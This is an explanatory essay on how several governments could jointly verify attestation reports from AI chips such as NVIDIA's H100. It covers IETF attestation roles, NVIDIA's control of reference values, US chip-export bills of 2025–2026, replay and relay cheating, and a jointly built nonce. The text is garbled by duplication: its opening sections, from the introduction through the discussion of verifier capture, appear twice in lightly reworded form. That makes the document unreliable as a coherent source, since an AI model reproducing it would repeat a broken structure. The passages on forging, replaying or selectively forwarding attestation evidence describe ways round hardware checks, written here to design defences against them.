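# Appraisal of AI chip attestations by several verifiers in different states

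## Chip attestation and the case for more than one verifier

Attestation is a way for a computer to prove something about itself to a party that cannot inspect it. An AI chip with this feature produces a signed statement about its identity and firmware, and a verifier checks the statement and decides whether to accept it. Companies already use attestation to confirm that a rented chip is genuine before they send it private data. Some researchers want governments to use it for a harder job, checking that the chips in one another's data centres follow an agreement. Who does the checking then becomes a political matter. One answer is for different governments or neutral bodies to each run a verifier, and to count a statement only when all, or enough, of the verifiers accept it. A joint verdict is the result that stands once enough verifiers agree.

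AI needs hardware, data and algorithms. Hardware is the easiest of these to control because it is physical, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Attestation with one verifier is already a commercial product, but appraisal by several governments is still an idea, and much of what can be said about it comes from proposals or from other fields.

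### One chip, one attestation

The usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes attestation as a set of roles. The attester is the device that reports on itself, here an AI chip or the server that holds it, and its signed statement is the evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence by checking it against keys, expected values and a policy, then issues a signed verdict, called an "attestation result". The relying party is whoever acts on the verdict.

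A verifier relies on information from other parties. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device's key belongs to genuine hardware, in a statement called an endorsement. A reference value provider, also usually the manufacturer, supplies the measurements that a healthy device should show. The verifier's owner writes the appraisal policy, which sets the rules for what counts as acceptable. One company can fill several of these roles, and NVIDIA fills most of them for its own chips.

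The NVIDIA H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that companies use to train large AI models. At the factory, NVIDIA fuses an identity key into the chip's silicon. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these GPUs, describes how this key supports a separate attestation key and a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's own root certificate. The chain is the endorsement. It lets anyone who trusts the root tell that a signature came from a real NVIDIA chip without having seen that chip.

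When the machine starts, it takes measurements, which are mostly hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the underlying code changes. NVIDIA lists measurements of the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware at start-up, settings during operation, and the driver's microcode. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a verifier might believe such a record because each layer of software measures the next one before starting it, so a tampered layer is recorded before it can run and change its own entry.

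Now a verifier asks for a report. It sends a nonce, a fresh random number (32 bytes in NVIDIA's format), and the driver passes the request to a processor inside the GPU, which returns the measurements and the nonce under one signature. Without the nonce, a cheating operator could record one good report and replay it all year while running altered firmware. The appraisal then goes roughly as a developer on NVIDIA's forum sets out in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*:

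1. Follow the certificates up to NVIDIA's root, and ask whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
2. Check the report's signature against the key in the chip's certificate.
3. Compare the measurements with the reference values for the installed driver and firmware.

The verifier also confirms that the nonce in the report is the one it sent, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists as a separate true-or-false field. It issues its verdict as a signed token. Intel (2026), which sells a verifier that covers NVIDIA's GPUs, publishes a sample token with about two dozen such fields for each chip and one overall pass or fail for the whole batch. In the sample, the certificates on the reference values expire in late 2027, but the chip's certificate runs to 31 December 9999, so in practice a chip's endorsement ends only if NVIDIA revokes it.

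The relying party then applies its own policy to decide what to do. A bank, for example, might refuse to deal with a machine that fails. The attester can carry the verdict to the relying party, like a passport, or the relying party can forward the evidence to a verifier and wait for the answer, as an employer does with a background check.

A pass gives the relying party limited information. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation gives no information about where a machine physically is. NVIDIA's list of measurements also includes no record of which model the chip trained. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss chips that would log traces of their activity for confidential analysis, but they class this as an unsolved technical problem. Attestation also depends on the chip's key staying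 secret, since anyone who steals the key can forge evidence.

### NVIDIA's part in every appraisal

NVIDIA offers three ways to verify attestations from its GPUs. The simplest is its own cloud verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (documentation last updated 30 July 2026). A customer sends evidence and gets back a signed token. The service works without an access key for now, but according to NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, every production user will eventually need one, and NVIDIA issues the keys.

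A customer can also run the verification software itself. The comparison then happens on the customer's machine, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows the software calling two NVIDIA cloud services, one for reference values and one for revocation status. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* says this route has "zero network dependencies after setup", which is hard to reconcile with those calls, and the same chart rates its network dependency as medium. Sites that want to be cut off from the internet can use Trust Outpost, which keeps local copies of both kinds of data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says access requires an agreement with the company.

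Other firms' verifiers still depend largely on NVIDIA to appraise its GPUs. In Intel's joint arrangement with NVIDIA, Intel's service appraises the Intel processor in the server and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. Intel describes this as having "two independent verifiers", but each component gets only one check, and when NVIDIA's service is down Intel issues no verdict at all. Intel can use a local GPU verifier instead, but that verifier still takes its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. Trustee, an open-source verifier, also sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service when set up according to NVIDIA's instructions.

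A customer or a foreign ministry can do the comparison itself and write its own policy, but the endorsement, reference values and revocation status still come from NVIDIA. The reference values seem the hardest to replace, because NVIDIA generates them when it builds the driver and firmware. An outsider could archive them and compare copies with other governments, but could hardly recompute them without access to the source code and build process.

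RFC 9334 allows a verifier to partly avoid relying on the endorsement by examining a particular device, storing that device's key directly, and trusting only the devices on its list. A treaty body might enrol chips this way on delivery, but it would still need somebody to tell it what the firmware's hash should be.

### What each side fears

A host state is the state on whose territory, or under whose control, the chips operate. Suppose it has several thousand GPUs and has agreed with a rival on what they may run. If the rival's agency runs the only verifier, the host state has good reason to worry about false rejection, the refusal of a compliant chip. This could happen by mistake, for example because the verifier holds an out-of-date reference value. The agency might also reject chips deliberately during a crisis, and the host state would have no verdict of its own with which to contest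 the refusal.

The host also has to worry about spying. NVIDIA tells users of its cloud verifier that it collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU. This is routine for an ordinary customer, but a rival with the same data on a defence ministry could count its chips, roughly map where they connect, and list which ones run firmware with known vulnerabilities. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover even that.

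If the host runs the verifier, the rival sees signed verdicts and has to take them on trust. The rival fears false acceptance, in which the verifier passes a chip that breaks the rules, and the host has a strong incentive to let that happen. Birkholz and colleagues mostly set this problem aside, because their basic model assumes that nobody compromises the verifier after a relying party has stored its key. For more assurance, they suggest that the verifier first attest to the relying party, here the rival, which would show that it runs the expected software. This helps more against malware than against a government that owns the verifier and therefore writes its policy.

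A Chinese ministry, for one, is unlikely to accept NVIDIA as a neutral verifier, because the company is American and answers to American courts and regulators. The general worry is that a verifier could be captured, meaning that an interested party controls its verdicts through hacking, bribery, legal compulsion or state order. A single international agency would be more neutral, but it would also be a single target, and each state would have to believe that the other had not already captured it.

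Several verifiers in different states are meant to remove that single target. If a chip needs acceptance from at least two verifiers, capturing one is not enough to pass a bad chip. I think this protection against false acceptance is the best argument for the arrangement.

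## Chip attestation and the case for more than one verifier

Attestation is a way for a computer to prove something about itself to a party that cannot inspect it. An AI chip with this feature produces a signed statement about its identity and firmware, and a verifier decides whether to accept the statement after checking it. Companies already use attestation to make sure that a rented chip is genuine before they send it private data. Some researchers want governments to use it for a harder task, checking that the chips in one another's data centres follow an agreement. The choice of verifier then becomes a political matter. One answer is for different governments or neutral bodies each to run a verifier, and for a statement to count only when all of them, or enough of them, have accepted it. The result that enough verifiers agree on is called a joint verdict.

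AI needs hardware, data and algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that hardware is the easiest of these to control because it is physical. Attestation with one verifier is already sold commercially, but appraisal by several governments is still an idea, and much of what can be said about it comes from proposals or from other fields.

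### One chip, one attestation

The usual vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Its *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes attestation as a set of roles. The attester is the device that reports on itself, here an AI chip or the server that holds it, and its signed statement is called evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence by checking it against keys, expected values and a policy, then issues a signed verdict called an "attestation result". The relying party is whoever acts on the verdict.

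A verifier relies on information from other parties. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, provides an endorsement, which is a statement that the device's key belongs to genuine hardware. A reference value provider, usually also the manufacturer, supplies the measurements that a healthy device should show. The verifier's owner writes the appraisal policy, which sets the rules for what counts as acceptable. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and one company fills most of them for NVIDIA's chips.

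At the factory, NVIDIA fuses an identity key into the silicon of each H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that companies use to train large AI models. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of these GPUs, describes a separate attestation key and a chain of five certificates that both depend on the identity key. The chain ends at NVIDIA's root certificate and serves as the endorsement. Anyone who trusts the root can tell that a signature came from a real NVIDIA chip without having seen that chip.

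When the machine starts, it takes measurements. These are mostly hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the code changes. According to NVIDIA, its measurements cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state of the hardware at start-up, settings during operation, and the driver's microcode. Birkholz and colleagues explain why a verifier might believe such a record. Each layer of software measures the next one before starting it, so a tampered layer starts too late to edit its own entry.

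Now a verifier asks for a report. It sends a nonce, a fresh random number (32 bytes in NVIDIA's format), and the driver passes the request to a processor inside the GPU, which returns the measurements and the nonce under one signature. Without the nonce, a cheating operator could record one good report and replay it all year while running altered firmware. The appraisal then goes roughly as a developer on NVIDIA's forum sets out in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*:

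1. Follow the certificates up to NVIDIA's root, and ask whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
2. Check the report's signature against the key in the chip's certificate.
3. Compare the measurements with the reference values for the installed driver and firmware.

The verifier also checks that the nonce in the report is the one it sent, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* has a true-or-false field for the result. The verifier then issues its verdict as a signed token. Intel (2026), whose verifier covers NVIDIA's GPUs, publishes a sample with about thirty fields for each chip and one overall pass or fail for the batch. The certificates on the sample's reference values expire in late 2027, but the chip's own certificate runs to the last day of the year 9999, so in practice a chip's endorsement ends only if NVIDIA revokes it.

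The relying party uses its own policy to decide how to act on the verdict. A bank, for example, might refuse to deal with a machine that fails. The attester can present the verdict to the relying party, as a traveller presents a passport, or the relying party can forward the evidence to a verifier and wait for the answer, as an employer does with a background check.

A pass gives the relying party limited information. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation does not show where a machine physically is. None of the measurements on NVIDIA's list records which model the chip trained, either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would log traces of their activity for confidential analysis, but warns that this approach still has unsolved technical problems. All of this depends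 on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who steals the key can forge evidence.

### NVIDIA's part in every appraisal

NVIDIA offers three ways to verify attestation evidence from its GPUs. The simplest is its cloud verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (documentation last updated 30 July 2026). A customer sends the evidence and gets back a signed token. The service works without an access key for now, but according to NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* every production user will eventually need one, and NVIDIA issues the keys.

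A customer can also run the verification software and make the comparison on its own machine. In the workflow in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the software still relies on two NVIDIA cloud services, one for reference values and one for revocation status. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* lists this route as having "zero network dependencies after setup", which seems inconsistent with that workflow, and the same chart rates its network dependency as medium. Sites that want to stay cut off from the internet can use Trust Outpost, which keeps local copies of both kinds of data. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

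Using other verifiers does little to reduce reliance on NVIDIA. In Intel's joint arrangement with NVIDIA, Intel's service appraises the Intel processor in the server and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. Intel describes this as having "two independent verifiers", but each component gets only one check, and Intel issues no verdict at all when NVIDIA's service is down. Intel can use a local GPU verifier instead, but that verifier still takes its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. Trustee, an open-source verifier, also sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service when set up according to NVIDIA's instructions.

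A customer or a foreign ministry can compare a chip's attestation with the reference values itself and write its own policy, but NVIDIA still supplies the endorsement, the reference values and the revocation status. The reference values look the hardest to replace, because NVIDIA generates them when it builds the driver and firmware. An outsider could archive them and compare copies with other governments, but would find it very hard to recompute them without access to the source code and the build process.

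RFC 9334 allows a partial alternative to the endorsement. A verifier can examine a particular device, store that device's key directly, and trust only the devices on its list. A treaty body might enrol chips this way on delivery, but it would still need someone to tell it what the firmware's hash should be.

### What each side fears

Suppose several thousand GPUs operate on one state's territory or under its control, and this host state has agreed with a rival on what they may run. If the rival's agency runs the only verifier, the host state has good reason to worry about false rejection, the refusal of a compliant chip. This could happen by mistake, for example because the verifier holds an out-of-date reference value. The agency could also refuse chips deliberately during a crisis, and the host state would have no verdict of its own to set against the refusal.

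The host also has to worry about spying. NVIDIA tells users of its cloud verifier that it collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU. This is routine for an ordinary customer, but a rival with the same data on a defence ministry could count the ministry's chips and roughly map where they connect. The rival could also use the firmware versions in the evidence to identify chips with known vulnerabilities. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover that work too.

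If the host runs the verifier, the rival sees signed verdicts and has to take them on trust. The rival fears false acceptance, in which the verifier passes a chip that breaks the rules, and the host has a strong incentive to let that happen. Birkholz and colleagues mostly assume this problem away. In their basic model, a relying party stores the verifier's key and trusts that nobody has compromised the verifier since. For more assurance, they suggest that the verifier first attest to the relying party, which would show the rival that the host's verifier runs the expected software. This helps more against malware than against a government that owns the verifier and therefore writes its policy.

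A Chinese ministry, for one, is unlikely to see NVIDIA as a neutral verifier, because the company is American and answers to American courts and regulators. The general worry is that a verifier could be captured, meaning that an interested party controls its verdicts through hacking, bribery, legal compulsion or state order. A single international agency would be more neutral than NVIDIA, but an interested party would need to capture only that one body, and each state would have to believe that the other had not already done so.

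Having verifiers in several states removes that single target. If a chip needs two or more acceptances, capturing one verifier is no longer enough to pass a bad chip. This is the best argument for the arrangement, but it addresses only false acceptance. If every verifier must accept, the rival's verifier has a veto, and the host must again fear false rejection. The host therefore gains only under a rule that lets the other verifiers outvote one refusal. The risk of spying is, if anything, greater, because more parties receive the evidence, unless the design limits what each can see.

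### What a joint verdict would be for

How much a wrong verdict matters depends on how the verdict is used. The stakes are lowest when the joint verdict is entered in a treaty compliance record, which shows that a given chip passed on a given date. Diplomats argue about gaps in the record, and a false rejection leads to some awkward meetings for the host state.

An export-licence condition has stronger consequences. A government lets chips leave the country provided that they keep passing appraisal, and a failure can stop the next shipment. The United States is already tightening conditions of this general kind. In November 2026 its Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access to AI hardware, which aims to stop Chinese firms from renting through the cloud what they cannot buy (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). Two weeks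 later NVIDIA said that it would require "neoclouds" (specialist firms that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The purpose is to prove where the GPUs are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Because the tool belongs to one company and supports one government's rules, a buyer state that disliked being judged only by NVIDIA and Washington might prefer a joint verdict, though this is speculation.

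The third use is permission to run, where the chip itself is the relying party and stops working unless it receives a fresh verdict. RFC 9334 includes a milder version of this idea, a watchdog timer that reboots a machine when good attestation results stop arriving. In a large data centre, one false rejection or even a slow verifier could halt a training run.

American lawmakers have been wary of going that far. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill with two parts, one to track chips sold under export licences and one to keep unlicensed chips from booting. The draft that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* analyses is milder. It avoids mandatory kill switches, prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, and leaves performance throttling to a later feasibility study. Baker and colleagues see the same danger at the international level,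 and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when a verification mechanism is also an enforcement tool. This is close to a joint verdict, except that the parties jointly approve the penalty rather than the appraisal.

### The position in December 2026

Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues wrote the main overviews of AI treaty verification, both in 2025, and neither relies on attestation alone. Baker and colleagues propose six layers. One is security features inside the chip, including attestation. Two use devices outside the chip, one with taps on the network between chips (including designs known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) and the other with sensors for things like power draw. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think the on-chip layer reveals the most about what chips do,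 but they also list severe security problems, such as untrusted suppliers, and expect that states may have to replace insecure chips. They think cheats will probably find ways around both the on-chip features and the outside devices until research advances a good deal.

Their scheme separates declared uses of chips from undeclared ones. Attestation covers only chips that somebody has enrolled, so adding verifiers does not help detect a hidden data centre, which sends evidence to none of them. Their scheme also gets its redundancy from different kinds of evidence. If five governments appraise the same signed report, they all rely on one piece of evidence. This protects against a dishonest government, but not against a chip that reports false information.

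Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes puts narrow-purpose verification hardware into data centres and adds a "mutually verified data center" that runs privacy-preserving computations. The states inspect this facility together so that they can all trust its results. A multi-verifier scheme addresses the same distrust by letting each state keep its own verifier and comparing the verifiers' results.

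The nearest equivalent in national law is the US Chip Security Act. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and that it would require chipmakers, before export, to build in a way to verify a chip's location. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) directs the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms", so a single government would set the standards.

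The industry's position on feasibility is unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a November interview in which Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could do it, though never in writing. According to the same article, the bill would accept facility inspections, company attestations or a location signal from the chip. A "company attestation" here is a firm's statement about its chips, which is much weaker evidence than a signed report from the chip itself.

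The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip measures for that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott had agreed to attach three export-control bills, chiefly the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban selling NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China. The Chip Security Act may well be one of the other two, but this is unconfirmed.

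There is no public sign that any two governments run a verifier together. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because governments could keep one secret, at least during a pilot.

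## How evidence reaches several verifiers and what it reveals to them

A joint verdict requires several verifiers to examine the same chip. How the evidence reaches them determines how much their agreement is worth and how much each government learns about the host state's hardware.

Engineers use the phrase "multiple verifiers" for two different designs. For example, three governments might each run a verifier for a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Under divided appraisal, one verifier checks the processor, another checks the GPU, and the third checks the software running on them. Under duplicate appraisal, all three verifiers check everything, so each can catch a wrong result from either of the others.

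The difference matters most when somebody captures a verifier. Suppose there are three verifiers, and an interested party has a 5% chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. Under divided appraisal, the chance that at least one part of the server goes without an honest check is 14%, compared with 5% if one verifier appraised the whole server. Under duplicate appraisal, if all three must accept, a bad server gets through only when the party has captured all three, a chance of 1 in 8,000. The 5% is invented, and the gap between divided and duplicate appraisal would shrink if one party could capture several verifiers at once, but divided appraisal would never become the safer of the two.

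### Divided appraisal

RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), the IETF's working group on attestation, has a current draft on divided appraisal. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a modern server contains parts from many suppliers, and probably no single company can check them all. A supplier may not want to give its reference values to somebody else's verifier, and a data centre can gain thousands of new chips of an unfamiliar kind at once. These reasons for splitting the work are commercial and don't include distrust between verifiers.

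In the hierarchical pattern, a lead verifier communicates with the server, and the other verifiers communicate only with the lead. The lead checks the outer signature on the server's evidence and stops if the signature is bad. Otherwise it splits the evidence into parts, sends each part to the verifier for that component, collects their signed results and combines them. It may also apply its own policy, so the overall verdict can depend on that policy even when every component has passed. Intel's arrangement with NVIDIA roughly follows this pattern, with Intel's service as the lead.

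Some machines sign only the whole bundle of evidence, so the signature no longer protects a part once the lead extracts it. Deshpande and colleagues require the lead to sign such a part before passing it on. The component verifier can then be sure of what the lead sent, but it must trust the lead's claim that the chip produced it, which should trouble a government that is suspicious of the lead.

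In the cascaded pattern, the server sends its evidence to any one verifier in a chain. That verifier appraises the part it can and forwards all the evidence, with its partial result, to the next. The last verifier combines the results and sends the combined result back along the chain to the first. In the hybrid pattern, a verifier partway along a chain acts as the lead for the verifiers after it.

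These arrangements depend on the verifiers trusting one another. In the hierarchical pattern, the lead and component verifiers fully trust each other. In the cascaded pattern, neighbouring verifiers trust each other, and the relying party has to trust every verifier in the chain because any of them might answer it. Deshpande and colleagues call a compromised lead "a single point of failure from a trust perspective", since it could approve a bad machine, combine the results wrongly or leak the evidence. In a chain, any compromised verifier can block the process or insert false results.

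The draft proposes hardening the lead verifier, keeping its keys in a secure environment and making its operation auditable. These measures protect better against hackers than against governments. The draft's threat model includes attackers who compromise verifiers, but it assumes that the keys for signing evidence and results stay safe, and a government that runs the lead verifier already holds that verifier's key.

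Some people who work on attestation have criticized the draft. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, argues that one broken verifier breaks the whole system, and that each extra verifier adds to what the relying party must trust. Fontaine (2026) made a similar point on the working group's mailing list, comparing trust to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In a reply on the same list, someone objected that a single large verifier also contains complex internal parts that the relying party must trust without seeing, so splitting it up need not add new risk.

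Sardar and Fontaine's objection to divided appraisal seems right for rival states, and the reply works better as a defence of divided appraisal within one company. Their objection doesn't apply to duplicate appraisal. If three verifiers check the same evidence and all must accept it, a single captured verifier cannot get a bad chip accepted, whatever it signs. Fontaine proposes a shared verifier to verify the others, but between rivals this would bring back the single target that using several verifiers was supposed to remove.

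The working group adopted the draft after a contentious call for opinions in April 2026. Deshpande and colleagues posted the first working-group version on 5 May, replacing their individual draft of February. The new version was due to expire on 6 November 2026 unless they renewed it, and no later version has been found.

### Duplicate appraisal

An older IETF draft is closer to what rival governments would need. Zhang, Labiod and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture*, begin with the danger of relying on one verifier, which an attacker might compromise or knock offline. They allow for verifiers that each judge a different part of the evidence, but their first example is a group of verifiers that all hold the same reference values and should therefore reach the same verdict. The sequence of messages is simple:

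1. The relying party sends one nonce to the attester.
2. The attester signs one report containing that nonce and returns it to the relying party.
3. The relying party forwards the same report to each of k verifiers.
4. Each verifier appraises the report and sends its verdict straight back.
5. The relying party combines the k verdicts. Zhang and colleagues leave the method open and offer majority voting as an example.

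The relying party supplies the nonce so that the chip has to sign only one report, rather than one for each verifier. The difference hardly matters with five governments, but Zhang and colleagues also consider data centres where hundreds of devices might need to check the same machine. There, they suggest that one verifier act as the relying party, forward the evidence to the others and share the combined result with the group. Rival states should avoid this version because it brings back a lead verifier.

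Verifiers can disagree even when no one is cheating, because one may hold older reference values or apply a stricter policy than another. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Verifier Manager" that recommends groups of verifiers that should agree.

The draft's security section contains only a placeholder, and the IETF lists its latest revision as expired. Zhang, Labiod and a third co-author, Birkholz, later helped write the 2026 draft on divided appraisal. Duplicate appraisal therefore seems to have no active IETF draft of its own, although a multi-state scheme depends on it.

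### Selective forwarding

If the chip's operator carries the verdicts to the relying party, it can withhold the unfavourable ones. Suppose the operator sends evidence from a doctored chip to verifiers A and B. A accepts it, perhaps because its reference values are out of date, and B rejects it. The operator then shows the relying party only A's verdict. Zhang and colleagues give this as one of the main ways in which using several verifiers can fail.

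The damage an operator can do by hiding rejections depends on the rule for counting verdicts. If one favourable verdict is enough, extra verifiers make cheating easier, since the operator can try each one until one accepts. If every verifier must accept, hiding a rejection gains nothing because the relying party notices the missing verdict. If three out of five must accept, the operator still needs three real acceptances, but it can conceal two rejections that might have prompted an inspection. It can also keep trying with new reports and collect mistaken acceptances from different verifiers on different days. To prevent this, each verdict should include a hash of the report it concerns, and the relying party should count only verdicts on the same report.

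Sending everything through the relying party removes the opportunity, because the operator never handles the verdicts, but it gives the relying party the same power. Zhang and colleagues point out that a relying party that can choose between verifiers may get a different answer depending on which it chooses. This is a small worry if the relying party is a treaty body with staff from both sides, but a larger one if it is the exporting country's licensing office, which might want to discard some acceptances during a trade dispute.

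A shared log deals with both. Each verifier posts its verdict to a record that all the parties can read, such as a transparency log, before anyone acts on the verdict. Everyone, including the verifier that issued it, can then see if a verdict is missing. The log needs to hold only the verdict and the hash of the report, so it doesn't have to publish the evidence.

Neither route works as well when the chip is its own relying party and needs a joint verdict to keep running. The host state controls the network around the chip and can drop any message, so a design that stops the chip only when a rejection arrives would be useless. Instead, the chip has to count fresh acceptances and stop when too few arrive. Withholding verdicts then hurts only the operator, though the chip cannot distinguish a broken cable from a refusal.

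### A nonce that no single party controls

In the sequence that Zhang and colleagues describe, each verifier trusts the relying party's assurance that the nonce is new. If the relying party colludes with the host, it can supply an old nonce together with the clean report that the chip signed at the time, and even honest verifiers run by their rivals may be fooled. Sardar warns that a nonce chosen by the attester gives no protection against replay, because the attester can prepare its evidence in advance. The same is true of a nonce chosen by a party that colludes with the attester.

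The 2026 draft doesn't solve this either. In the hierarchical pattern, the lead verifier checks freshness for all the verifiers, and in a chain, the first verifier to receive the evidence does. Deshpande and colleagues require the verifiers to pass the nonce along with the evidence, but a verifier that didn't help choose the nonce cannot tell when it was chosen.

The obvious fix is for every verifier to contribute. Each of n verifiers draws a random 32-byte value, r₁ to rₙ, and sends it to the relying party. The relying party computes

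N = H(L, r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256 and L is a label that names the agreement, the round and the order of the verifiers. It sends N to the chip as the nonce. Later it gives each verifier the chip's report and the full list of values. Each verifier checks that its own value is in the right place, recomputes the hash, and compares the result with the nonce in the report.

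This works even if everyone except verifier 3 is cheating. Suppose the cheats have a stock of old reports, each with its own nonce. They wait until verifier 3 releases r₃, then search for other values that, when hashed with r₃, produce one of the old nonces. If the hash is a good 256-bit one, they can do no better than guess. Even with a trillion old reports and 2⁸⁰ guesses (about a million billion billion), their chance of success is about 1 in 10⁴¹. Verifier 3 can therefore be sure that the chip signed the report after r₃ came out, without trusting anyone else's random numbers.

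The hash is essential because, if the parties combined their values with bitwise exclusive-or instead, the last one to contribute could work out which value would reproduce an old nonce. With the hash, the last contributor can still try many values and pick a result it likes, which would make a lottery unfair but does not harm a nonce.

A fleet of thousands of chips needs only one round of random values. The relying party can give each chip its own nonce by hashing N together with the chip's position on the enrolment list, and any verifier can repeat the calculation. Each nonce is 32 bytes long, as NVIDIA's format requires, so today's chips could use it as they are. Neither IETF draft proposes a joint nonce, but one can be built from standard parts.

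A verifier learns only that the chip signed the report after the verifier released its value and before the report arrived. If the relying party holds the report for a week, that window is a week long, so each verifier needs to set a deadline. The round also has to close, and a verifier whose value arrives too late cannot vouch for the freshness of that round and should abstain. A dishonest relying party therefore has a reason to claim falsely that a value was late. Posting the values to the shared log would expose the false claim.

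A fresh nonce also shows only that some genuine chip answered just now. Sardar distinguishes replay, the reuse of a device's old evidence, from relay, in which a cheater forwards the challenge to a different, genuine device and presents its answer. A host state with one clean GPU could relay every challenge to it. The certificate in an ordinary NVIDIA report would reveal this, because every answer would identify the same chip. But that certificate is one of the things the host would most like to hide.

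### What the evidence gives away

In the simplest form of duplicate appraisal, every verifier receives the complete report. Every member therefore sees the host's chips, firmware and network addresses, which the host already feared showing to one rival. Repeated rounds also show changes over time, so a rival could see when a new batch of chips arrived, or that one site took six weeks to install a security patch.

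Routing the evidence through the relying party hides the network addresses from the verifiers, but NVIDIA can still learn about the fleet. If five verifiers each ask NVIDIA whether it has revoked a particular chip's certificate, the company can see that the chip is being appraised, even though it has no vote on the result. Checking local copies of the revocation data, like those kept by NVIDIA's Trust Outpost, would avoid this.

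*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains why adding operators improves integrity but puts secrets at greater risk. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor. If many operators run the same computation in TEEs, one honest operator is enough to notice a wrong result, but every operator that holds a secret is another place it can leak from. The post is about operators, but the same reasoning applies to verifiers. With the invented 5% risk used earlier, three verifiers cut the chance of a false acceptance to 1 in 8,000 but raise the chance that a captured verifier leaks the evidence from 5% to 14%.

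Even that is too optimistic for a host state, because the rival owns its verifier and can read the evidence it receives without having to capture it. Neutral members are not safe either. According to the post, in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which are demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell its customer. A neutral body that kept its evidence on an American cloud service might never find out that someone had read it.

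Zhang and colleagues seem to have run into this difficulty. Their July 2024 version listed protecting confidential data from a single corrupt verifier as one use for several verifiers. The October version dropped it without explanation. That use would have been hard to defend for duplicate appraisal, because a corrupt verifier could leak just as much as a sole verifier could, and there would be more verifiers that could be corrupt.

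The case for dividing the appraisal among verifiers is stronger. Deshpande and colleagues argue that a careful design can improve privacy, because no single verifier needs to see all the evidence. This was also disputed in April 2026, in an exchange that Deshpande (2026) answered on the mailing list. Thomas Fossati of the software organisation Linaro suggested making the evidence unreadable to the lead verifier, which would only pass sealed parts to the right recipients. Sardar replied that the draft contained no such mechanism and revealed identifying data to both the lead and the component verifiers. The May version recommends encrypting sensitive evidence so that only the intended verifier can read it, but it leaves the method to others.

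Encrypting the evidence would do little to keep it confidential in duplicate appraisal, because encryption hides it from the relying party and eavesdroppers but every verifier is an intended reader. The host also cannot remove the sensitive fields, because an NVIDIA chip puts all its measurements under one signature, which fails if any field is missing. NVIDIA could change the format so that the host could reveal one field at a time. Without such a change, the verifiers need a way to confirm that a report passes without reading it.

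### Showing less to each verifier

The most established technique hides the device's identity. In Direct Anonymous Attestation, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret credential, and the chip proves that it holds a valid one without revealing which. The verifier checks the proof against one public key for the whole group of chips. The IETF has been adapting this method to its own set of attestation roles, and its drafts include a March 2025 version of this work.

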